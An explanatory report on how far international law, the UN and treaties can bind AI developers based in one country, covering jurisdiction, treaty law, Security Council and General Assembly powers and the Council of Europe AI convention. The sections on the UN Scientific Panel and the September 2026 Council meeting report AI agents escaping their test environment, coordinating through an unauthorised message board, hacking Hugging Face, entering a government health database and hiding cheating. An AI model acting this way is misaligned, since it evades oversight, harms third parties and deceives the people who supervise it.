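# What the United Nations and treaties can and cannot enforce over AI developed in a single country

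## How international law reaches an AI company, and why it needs the home state's consent

International law is the body of rules that states accept in their dealings with one another. Most of it comes from treaties, which are written agreements between states, and from custom, which is what states regularly do because they believe the law requires it. There is no world legislature or police force above governments. The United Nations (UN), to which nearly every state belongs, can recommend almost anything but can give binding orders only in narrow circumstances. International rules about artificial intelligence (AI) therefore reach an AI company through governments, mainly that of its home state, where the company is based and trains its systems.

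For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, the home state is usually the United States or China. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Companies alone built 87 of the 95 models in the survey's breakdown by sector, including 19 from OpenAI, 12 from Google and 11 from Alibaba. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical significance or citations, so the list is incomplete and includes models that are not at the frontier.

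Compute, the computing work done to train or run a system, is even more concentrated. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. A rule that doesn't reach the United States therefore leaves out most of the activity, however many other states accept it.

### Making law about conduct abroad, and enforcing it there

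Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, property and conduct. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes its definitions from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, an American summary of foreign relations law. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make law, as when a parliament caps the size of AI training runs. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority to apply law through courts or tribunals, as when a judge finds that a company broke the cap. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to compel obedience, as when officers enter the building and switch off the servers.

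The classic case on the limits of these powers concerns the French mail steamer *Lotus*, which cut the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* in two on the high seas on 2 August 1926, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that Turkey could not try a Frenchman for conduct aboard a French ship unless it could point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, and in 1927 it ruled for Turkey.

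The judges held that the rules binding states come from the states' own consent, so restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. This gave states wide discretion to make laws and hold trials at home. Turkey could try Demons as long as no rule prohibited it, and the collision had in any case taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the judges treated like Turkish territory. They were stricter about enforcement, holding that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. Turkey stayed within that limit because it arrested Demons in its own port.

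States' wide discretion over lawmaking has since narrowed. *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (United Nations, 2014), an annex that the International Law Commission wrote in 2006, describes laws that reach conduct abroad as increasingly common, partly because of multinational corporations. But the Commission wanted each such law to rest on a recognised link, such as the person's nationality or the conduct's effects at home. The *Restatement (Fourth)* similarly requires a "genuine connection", and Ryngaert warns that some links are too weak to count, such as when a foreign payment's only tie to the United States is that it clears in dollars through an American bank account.

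International law still bars a state from enforcing its laws in another state's territory without that state's consent. The United Nations annex restates this rule and cites the case of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official whom Israeli agents captured in Argentina and took to Israel for trial. In 1960, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation.

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, starts from the same premise. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, so no member can legislate for another. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which a later section covers. How a government regulates its own technology companies looks like a domestic matter unless the state has accepted an international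 obligation on the subject, usually by treaty. A state that has done so can no longer treat the subject as its business alone.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. That matters less than it otherwise would, because the convention largely writes down existing custom. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a guide to the text, describes it as arguably binding on every state for that reason, including those that never joined.

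Representatives of the states negotiate a treaty's text and then adopt it. At a large conference, adoption takes a two-thirds vote unless the states choose another rule. Adoption settles the wording but does not bind any state to the treaty. States normally sign the treaty next. They can agree that signing is enough to bind them, but for a major treaty they usually also require ratification, the formal act by which a signatory accepts the treaty as binding. Ratification can depend on domestic politics. For example, an American president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have voted for it.

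Under article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and only until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that had signed a cap on AI training could therefore end this duty by announcing that it no longer intended to join.

Ratification takes full effect only when the treaty enters into force. The drafters set the condition for this, often a certain number of ratifications. If they set none, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. An AI treaty that required only a few ratifications could enter into force quickly, but perhaps without any state that hosts a frontier developer. Requiring ratification by both the United States and China would let either country prevent it from entering into force.

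A state is a party to a treaty if it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties must perform the treaty in good faith (article 26) and cannot use their domestic law to justify failing to do so (article 27). The treaty normally binds each party across its entire territory (article 29). A treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party without that state's consent (article 34), and a non-party takes on an obligation only if it accepts that obligation expressly and in writing (article 35).

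A state joining a treaty can make a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for itself. A government might ratify a cap on training runs but exempt its military projects. A reservation is allowed unless the treaty prohibits it or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Other states can object, and twelve months of silence normally count as acceptance. A state that accepts the military exemption may also rely on it in its dealings with the state that made it. If only a few states negotiated the treaty, and each consented only because all the others would apply the whole text, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. That rule would probably apply to a cap among the handful of states with frontier developers.

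Article 38 of the United Nations convention allows a treaty rule, in principle, to bind non-parties despite article 34 once the rule has become customary international law. For that to happen, states must generally follow the rule because they believe the law requires it, and a state that objects persistently while the custom is forming can normally stay outside it. A custom against large training runs would be hard to prove while the country with most of the world's AI compute continued to permit them.

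States also adopt many texts that create no legal duty. Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted in November 2021. If a government copies such a text into national law, it becomes binding through that law. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, finds in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that the existing frameworks, resolutions and principles all suffer from limited scope, exclusivity, the lack of an enforcement mechanism, or some combination of these.

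### From the state to the company

Only states can be parties to the treaties that the Vienna Convention covers, so a company such as OpenAI or Alibaba cannot join one and normally has no duties under it. International criminal law applies directly to individuals for crimes such as genocide, but no comparable body of law exists for training an AI model.

A treaty's duties fall on the government, which has to turn them into national law. To cap training runs, a government would need a statute that defines a run and sets the limit, an agency with the power to demand records and enter data centres, and penalties large enough to matter to a company with billions to spend. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes domestic law automatically, but if it contained only a cap, someone would still have to measure the runs. The company's obligations come from the statute, so if parliament never passes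 one, the state breaks the treaty but the company has still trained its model lawfully.

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, expects most rules on AI to depend on states in this way even if an international AI agency is created. Figueroa sees that dependence as the weak point, arguing that technology companies often have more resources than the countries they operate in and that many governments lack the expertise to supervise them. This is a serious concern for a small state with one foreign-owned data centre. It applies less to the United States, which has regulators, courts and jurisdiction over the developers. However, a treaty does not oblige the US government to use those powers until the United States joins it.

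### A cap that 150 states ratify and the United States does not

Suppose that 150 states ratify a treaty capping every training run at a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of compute. The United States neither signs nor ratifies. A laboratory in California wants to train above the cap. It also rents a data centre in one of the 150 states, and it sells access to its models there. (California is the natural place for the example: The Next Web (2026) reports that the state accounted for $218 billion of the $285.9 billion in private AI investment in the United States in 2025.)

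Under Article 34, the treaty does not bind the United States, so Congress has no treaty duty to legislate, and the California laboratory can train above the cap unless an American law forbids it. The 150 governments could still pass laws against training runs above the cap anywhere in the world, but whether they may do so depends on their link to the run. The *Restatement (Fourth)*, reprinted in the H2O legal casebook's *Territorial Principle*, recognises a state's jurisdiction over conduct with a "substantial effect" in its territory. A government would have to argue that a training run in California has such an effect before anybody has used the model, and a risk of future harm might not be enough.

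Even if that argument succeeds, inspectors from the 150 states may not enter the Californian building, copy its records or seize its chips without American permission. The states could arrest an executive who landed at one of their airports, much as Turkey arrested Demons. They should also expect resistance, because states that think a foreign law overreaches have protested and passed blocking statutes, which forbid people at home to comply with it. The International Law Commission's examples include the response to the American Helms-Burton Act of 1996, a sanctions law on Cuba. The United States could respond to a foreign ban on Californian training runs in the same way.

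The rented data centre is different, because it stands in a party's territory and the treaty obliges that state to apply the cap there. A state's authority over property and conduct in its own territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction, and being American does not exempt the tenant. Once the state has passed its law, its officers can inspect the machines, stop a run and fine the operator.

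The United States still has some influence. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (1987) recognises a state's power to make law for its nationals abroad as well as at home, and Congress could use that power to forbid the laboratory to hand over its training records. The laboratory would then have two conflicting orders, but only the host state could send officers into the building.

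The laboratory's easiest response is to move the training run to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that at most about 28% of the compute added since 2022 is outside the country, so a company that gives up foreign data centres could still bid for most of the world's supply. A run split between the United States and the treaty party's territory would be harder to police. The party could count the operations on its own territory, but it would need American cooperation to verify the rest, and the laboratory could keep each part below the limit.

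A cap on training does not by itself restrict sales. If the treaty or a party's own law also bans the sale of models trained above the cap, that state can enforce the ban within its territory. It can fine the developer's local subsidiary, seize local assets, forbid its businesses to buy access and order network operators to block the service. The European Union similarly imposes duties on companies as a condition of access to its market, as a later section explains.

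This gives the laboratory a reason to respect the cap in California, where no party can compel it to. The strength of that reason depends on how much the market is worth to the laboratory. One small state closing its market would hardly change the laboratory's plans, but 150 states acting together might. The laboratory could also withdraw its staff and assets from a party's territory and serve customers there over the internet from California. The party could still try to block the connection, but to collect a fine it would need an American court, and American courts do not generally enforce foreign penalties.

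## What the UN can recommend and what it can order

The 150 states in that example would probably also take their complaint to the United Nations. Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, so 150 of them could pass almost any resolution, including a call for a worldwide cap on training runs. The United States would be free to ignore it. Under articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss nearly any subject and make recommendations about it. Its binding decisions mostly concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget, the admission of members and elections to UN bodies.

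The 15-member Security Council can give orders that bind every UN member, including states that voted against them or had no vote. But any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can block such an order.

### The General Assembly and its two AI bodies

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States led the work on it, and the Morning Star, a British newspaper, reported that 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. That July, China led a second resolution, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Neither resolution requires a government to pass a law or a company to change a model.

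An Assembly resolution can later gain some legal weight as evidence that states regard a rule as customary law. The International Court of Justice accepted this in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but it declined to find a customary ban on using them. Although the Assembly had repeatedly condemned their use, the judges noted that many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained. A contested AI resolution would be weak evidence for the same reason.

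In August 2025 the Assembly went further and created two permanent AI bodies without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who do not represent their governments. They must assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and write a yearly summary report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 over American objections, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. They serve three-year terms and include two Americans and two Chinese. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member.

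In September 2026 the Panel published a brief on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The brief covers an incident from that July (*From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, Center on International Cooperation, New York University, 2026). A group of agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environment, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Both companies had already published accounts of what happened, and Hugging Face's timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The Panel has no power to demand such records if a company withholds them.

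The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI policy, with companies, researchers and civil-society groups also taking part. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, quotes the founding resolution. It says the Dialogue's meetings will be held alongside existing UN events rather than as a separate conference. The first is to be in Geneva in 2026.

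That session lasted two days in July 2026. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, which the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes. The summary records broad areas of agreement, with the protection of children from AI-related harm prominent among them. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on a few priorities. According to the Center, admitting every country makes such a forum legitimate but also makes it harder for the participants to agree on anything of substance.

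The Panel and the Dialogue can give negotiators a shared account of the evidence and a place to meet. Neither can inspect a data centre, compel a company to disclose anything or impose a penalty, and both mandates exclude military AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has had a similar role for decades. Governments relied on its assessments when they negotiated the climate treaties, but it has never been able to limit any country's emissions.

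### The vote of November 2026

The Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus, but fifteen months later its members split over a draft resolution on support for them. Russia submitted the draft to the Second Committee, where all 193 members discuss economic and development questions. The committee approved it in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes the text as fairly modest. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development.

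The objections concerned process and sponsorship more than any burden the draft would impose. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, argued that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks in that process had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the United Kingdom said the vote showed a lack of consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

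Russia replied that the draft duplicated no existing process. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a success against Western opposition. Cuba argued that developing countries need a real part in making AI and writing its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to attend the next Dialogue properly.

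Committee approval only recommends a resolution to the full Assembly, which then adopts or rejects it. The Assembly usually takes up the committee's drafts in a batch near the end of the year. In 2024, for example, the committee's rapporteur presented 39 draft resolutions together, according to the United Nations. As of 5 December 2026, there was no report that the full Assembly had voted on the AI draft.

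The same 193 states vote at both stages, so the outcome will probably be similar. Abstentions do not count, so the draft won 79 of 136 votes, or 58%. That is enough for an ordinary resolution, but if the Assembly treated the matter as an "important question", article 18 of the Charter would require two-thirds, or 91 votes. The resolution would not be legally binding in either case.

### How the Security Council gives an order

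The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. When states join the UN, they agree under article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council can impose new obligations on them without a new treaty or ratification. Under article 103, the duty to comply also prevails over a state's other treaties. A government that the Council had ordered to stop exporting chips could not use a trade agreement as an excuse to continue.

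Many of the Security Council's texts are not binding. The Council usually means to bind states when it "decides" something, but usually not when it "urges" or "calls upon" them to act. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that whether a text is binding depends on its wording, the debate that led to it and the Charter articles the Council relied on. In practice, the Council gives most of its orders to unwilling states under Chapter VII of the Charter, which works in steps.

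The Council must first find, under article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has applied the term to terrorism, the spread of nuclear weapons and, in 2014, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. So article 39 does not clearly prevent the Council from finding that a particular AI training run threatens the peace. But its members would have to be persuaded that a system that did not yet exist posed such a threat.

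The Council can call for provisional measures under article 40 while it considers what to do. For instance, it could ask a government to suspend a run for three months while experts examine the developer's safety tests.

Article 41 covers measures short of force. The Charter's examples are fully or partly cutting off trade, transport and communications, and severing diplomatic relations, but the Security Council can choose others. If a country hosted a dangerous training run, the Council could require all states to stop selling it AI chips or cloud services, or to freeze the developer's foreign bank accounts.

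If the Council considers that such measures would be inadequate or have already failed, article 42 allows it to use force. The UN has no army of its own. The Charter provides for governments to place troops at the Council's disposal under special agreements, but no government has ever concluded one, so the Council authorises willing states to act instead. In 1990 it authorised a coalition to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. In principle it could authorise a military strike on a data centre.

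Once the Council has made an article 39 finding and ordered enforcement measures, the exception in article 2(7) removes the protection for domestic affairs. A government's argument that its AI industry is its own business would then fail in law. The government might still disobey, as North Korea has for two decades, and the Council would depend on other states to apply pressure.

### Orders that made every state pass laws

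The Council has already used these powers to reach private actors worldwide. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which required all states to criminalize collecting or providing money for terrorism, freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, and deny them safe haven. Governments had 90 days to report to a new committee on what they had done.

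Some of these duties came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that had not yet entered into force because too few states had ratified it. The Council copied parts of the treaty into a Chapter VII resolution, which made them binding on every UN member at once. This precedent is especially relevant to AI because the United States or China might never ratify an AI treaty.

Resolution 1540 of April 2004 is an even closer parallel to AI, because it deals with dangerous technology in private hands. The Council adopted it, again unanimously, a few months after the exposure of a network that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had used to sell nuclear equipment to several countries. It requires every state to ban non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to enforce the ban. States must also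 account for the related materials, physically protect them and control their export.

A similar resolution for AI might require every state to license training runs above a set amount of compute, keep a register of large data centres and punish companies that train without a licence. Like a treaty, the resolution would apply to companies through national law, but no parliament could keep its country out by refusing to ratify.

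Resolution 1540 already requires states to have laws against terrorist groups developing biological weapons, which includes a group that uses a chatbot to do so. The resolution imposes no duty on the company that built the chatbot, unless one reads its requirement for controls on "related materials" very broadly. That term covers materials, equipment and technology included in treaties or national control lists, and its definition was not written with general-purpose AI models in mind.

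Both resolutions provide only weak means of checking whether states comply. The committee for resolution 1540 reviews governments' reports, helps them find assistance and visits countries that invite it. It cannot enter a laboratory on its own authority or fine a government that fails to enforce its laws. To do more about a particular country, the Council would have to adopt another resolution.

### Sanctions lists for people and companies

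The Council can also sanction named individuals and companies. It usually first sets up a sanctions regime for a conflict, a country or a terrorist movement, with a committee to run it. A state proposes a name to the committee and gives its reasons. If no member objects, the name is added to the list and every state must apply the sanctions. These often include freezing the target's assets and barring listed people from travel. The North Korea lists include trading companies and banks as well as officials.

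If an AI developer were listed, banks around the world would have to freeze its accounts, and customers and cloud providers outside its home country could no longer pay or supply it. But the committees consist of all 15 Council members and decide by consensus, so any member can block a listing, including the elected members, who have no veto in the Council itself. The United States could block a listing of OpenAI either by vetoing the sanctions regime or by objecting in the committee.

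The procedure has also been challenged in court. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent years on the Council's al-Qaida list without seeing the evidence against him. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union regulation that froze his assets because it violated his rights to be heard and to judicial review. The following year, the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from that list. A large AI company would have the lawyers to bring a similar challenge and would probably argue that the evidence of danger was speculative.

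### The objection that the Council was legislating

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 apply to all states, deal with a general kind of conduct and have no end date, whereas the Council's earlier sanctions responded to particular crises, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Critics call this legislation and argue that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate for the world. India and Pakistan both raised this objection in the open debate before the vote on resolution 1540. Both have nuclear weapons and neither has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave them a practical reason for concern. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, still voted for the resolution.

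The objection is partly that states normally choose which treaties to join, and a general resolution takes that choice away. It is also that fifteen governments write the rules for 193, and five of the fifteen can block any rule that goes against their own interests.

Defenders answer that article 39 lets the Council decide what threatens the peace, and that a threat can come from a general practice as easily as from one country. They can also point to the open-ended list of measures in article 41. The appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relied on article 41 in 1995, when they held that the Council had the power to create the tribunal. They added that the Council's discretion is limited by the purposes and principles of the Charter. Governments have reported under both resolutions and passed laws to implement them, which makes it harder to call the resolutions invalid.

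The Security Council probably has the legal power to adopt a general resolution on AI, but the political objection would be much stronger than it was in 2004. Hardly any government wanted terrorists to have nuclear weapons, but many governments want large AI models, and countries that hope to build their own would suspect the permanent members of protecting their own lead.

### Voting on an order to stop a training run

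Suppose a Security Council member proposes a Chapter VII resolution ordering a government to halt a training run on its territory. Under Article 27 of the Charter, the resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and no permanent member may vote against it. The article's wording requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long treated an abstention as compatible with that, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971. The outcomes below are hypothetical.

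| Where the run takes place | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 1 (United States) | 0 | Fails because of the veto |
| China | 11 | 1 (China) | 3 | Fails because of the veto |
| South Korea | 9 | 1 (an elected member) | 5 (all permanent members) | Passes |
| South Korea | 8 | 0 | 7 | Fails, one vote short |
| South Korea | 14 | 1 (United States) | 0 | Fails because of the veto |

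The Council therefore cannot order a halt to a run in the United States or China unless that country's government lets the order pass. A US president might conceivably do so in an emergency, so that the same halt would bind the rest of the world. But the president could also try to stop the run under American law, without the Council.

South Korea has no veto. If the draft passed, its government would have to stop the run regardless of Korean law, and the Council could impose sanctions if it refused. But South Korea is an American ally, and the last row of the table shows how much American protection could matter. That protection could also extend to an American company's data centre in the Gulf or South-East Asia. A country is exposed to a Council order only if no permanent member would veto it, either to defend the country or to protect a large interest in its AI industry.

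Little frontier development takes place outside the permanent members of the Security Council. Only six of the 2025 models that Stanford's AI Index assigned to a country or territory came from elsewhere, counting Hong Kong with China.

The veto can also make an order hard to lift. If the Council halted a run without setting an end date, it would need another resolution to lift the halt, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. A South Korean government would have good reason to fear that China or the United States might prolong the halt to hold back a competitor. Drafters could prevent this by having the order expire after, say, six months unless the Council renewed it.

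The United States could vote on a Chapter VII order against itself. Article 27(3) of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. Chapter VII was left out deliberately, because the great powers would not have joined an organisation that could order sanctions or war against them over their objection.

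The sponsors could rewrite their draft under Chapter VI and then argue that the United States must abstain as a party to the dispute. If they succeeded, they would get a recommendation, which the United States could ignore. The argument could also fail, because permanent members have often denied that a "dispute" exists or that they are party to it. A rare clear case of a party abstaining is the Eichmann affair of 1960, when Argentina, then an elected member, did not take part in the vote on its own complaint against Israel.

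### What the Assembly can do after a veto

After a veto, the matter can move back to the General Assembly. In 1950, when the Soviet Union was blocking Council action on the Korean War, the Assembly adopted the *Uniting for Peace* resolution. It allows an emergency special session within 24 hours if disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting. Any nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can call the session. The veto does not apply to the Council's vote because the decision is procedural.

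On 25 February 2022, for example, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine. Two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly, although Russia voted against it. On 2 March the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to 5 that Russia withdraw, but Russian troops stayed. Since April 2022 the Assembly has also met automatically to debate each veto, so a permanent member that uses one has to expect public criticism.

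For the California training run, the Assembly could recommend that all states stop selling certain equipment to the laboratory. *Uniting for Peace* also provides for recommending armed force, but only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, so a run that merely threatened the peace would not qualify. Governments could choose to follow the recommendation together, which might have a real effect if the countries that make essential chip-making machines took part. However, a recommendation does not clearly free governments from their trade treaties in the way that a binding Council decision does.

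### The Council's debates on frontier AI

The Council has held several meetings on AI. A veto cannot block them because setting the agenda is a procedural matter. The United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. South Korea held a high-level debate in September 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told that meeting that countries will need agreements they can verify because they may not trust one another, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

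On 23 September 2026, France, which held the Council's rotating presidency, convened the first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The summer's incidents gave the meeting some urgency. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

To explain why the subject belonged in the Council, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses, the Center on International Cooperation reports. This argument is close to the reasoning behind resolution 1540 and could support a finding under article 39 if the Council wanted to make one. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, also urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Shang and Tan's report for the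 Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

The United States rejected that direction. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He added that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. He had already "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI at the 2025 debate, as quoted in Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. The United States had led the Assembly's first AI resolution in 2024 under a different administration.

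China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and for developing countries to have a stronger voice in it. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he also called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and for humans to keep the final decision over military AI. In a part of the speech aimed at Washington, Fu defended every country's right to choose its own AI products and criticised exclusive technological "small circles", a term Chinese officials tend to use for American-led restrictions.

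China's position is more favorable to the UN than the American one, but it commits China to little. Fu asked for a framework based on broad consensus, which China could shape or refuse, and China could still veto any binding Council decision. Nothing in Xinhua's account suggests that China offered to let outsiders inspect its laboratories or limit its training runs. Russia, which also has a veto, wants governments to decide on controls at the national level, as Shang and Tan report. So three of the five permanent members have given little sign that they would accept a binding order about their own developers.

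Bengio, now a co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, told the Council that agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said. Stanciuc reports that Bengio called the AI race a product of the companies' own choices, rejecting their frequent argument that they cannot slow down because their competitors will not, and asked for the licensing of frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) adds that he sought a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

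Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone (Reuters, *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful*, 2026). He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. The proposals that followed were more cautious: common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly found threats.

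Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to evaluate frontier systems and verify that states keep their commitments, common tests of misuse and loss-of-control risks, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. The biological weapons ban would be the easiest to agree on because resolution 1540 already covers much of it. Verification would be far harder because governments would have to let someone check their compliance.

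Both executives have an interest in the rules that governments choose. International standards could burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI or Anthropic, and asking governments to cooperate requires less sacrifice than stopping a training run. Still, their proposals would expose their companies to more outside scrutiny than American law currently imposes, so self-interest alone does not explain them very well.

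The meeting created no legal obligations. It was a briefing at which experts and ministers spoke, and the Council adopted no decision that article 25 could make binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and the governments could all change their plans the next day without breaking any promise enforceable in international law.

The Council returned to technology on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for common baselines for frontier AI systems, shared methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He also wanted the companies that build the systems to be held accountable. The Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Council's attention under article 99 of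 the Charter but has no vote there. As of 5 December 2026, there was no report of a Council resolution ordering any of these measures.

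## The AI treaties that exist or are being negotiated

The Security Council has not ordered any rules for AI, so binding international rules made specifically for AI have to come from treaties. One such treaty exists but is not yet in force. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing rules for autonomous weapons, and in July 2026 China launched an international AI organisation.

### What the Framework Convention requires

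The first binding treaty devoted to AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, took part in the negotiations, but China did not.

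The convention covers an AI system from design to retirement if the system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Suppose a party's welfare office uses a model to decide who receives housing benefit. Under article 14, the government must ensure that the office documents the system, that rejected applicants get enough information to contest the decision, and that they can complain to an authority. Article 16 requires measures to identify, monitor and reduce the risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate". Each party must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but makes that decision itself.

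These duties concern AI's effects on people's rights. The convention does not limit compute or require a licence for training runs, so a party could allow a laboratory to train a model of any size without breaching the convention.

The wording also leaves governments a lot of discretion. Most articles require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), existing laws can be enough, and even guidance with no legal force can count as a measure. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the deliberate choice of a loose "framework" to a 2020 feasibility study, which argued that detailed rules might be premature, deter states from joining and obstruct innovation.

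Stoyanova thinks the convention's abstract obligations are not necessarily weak, because the convention ties them to human rights law. That seems right for the welfare office, since courts have plenty of experience with unfair official decisions. The tie to human rights law helps less with a model that might assist in a cyberattack or escape its developer's control, because there are few human rights precedents for such cases.

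### The choice over private companies

A party to the Council of Europe convention must apply it to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs facial recognition for the police. For other companies, article 3 only requires the party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The party can do this by applying the convention's main obligations to these companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which option it has chosen, and it can change the declaration at any time.

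The second option can require very little of a party. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says that a party does not necessarily need new legislation and may use voluntary measures. If the United States ratified the treaty, it could declare that voluntary safety commitments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were its appropriate measures. Another party would find it hard to prove that this broke the treaty.

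Norway has declared that it will apply the main obligations to companies. The European Union has declared that it will do the same through its existing AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures instead.

Stoyanova's review of the drafts concludes that the convention offers less protection because it regulates companies only indirectly. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, considers the treaty not especially binding because of the opt-in. This is a slight overstatement, since every party has to do something about private AI and report on it. But a government that wants to leave its developers alone could comply with very little effort.

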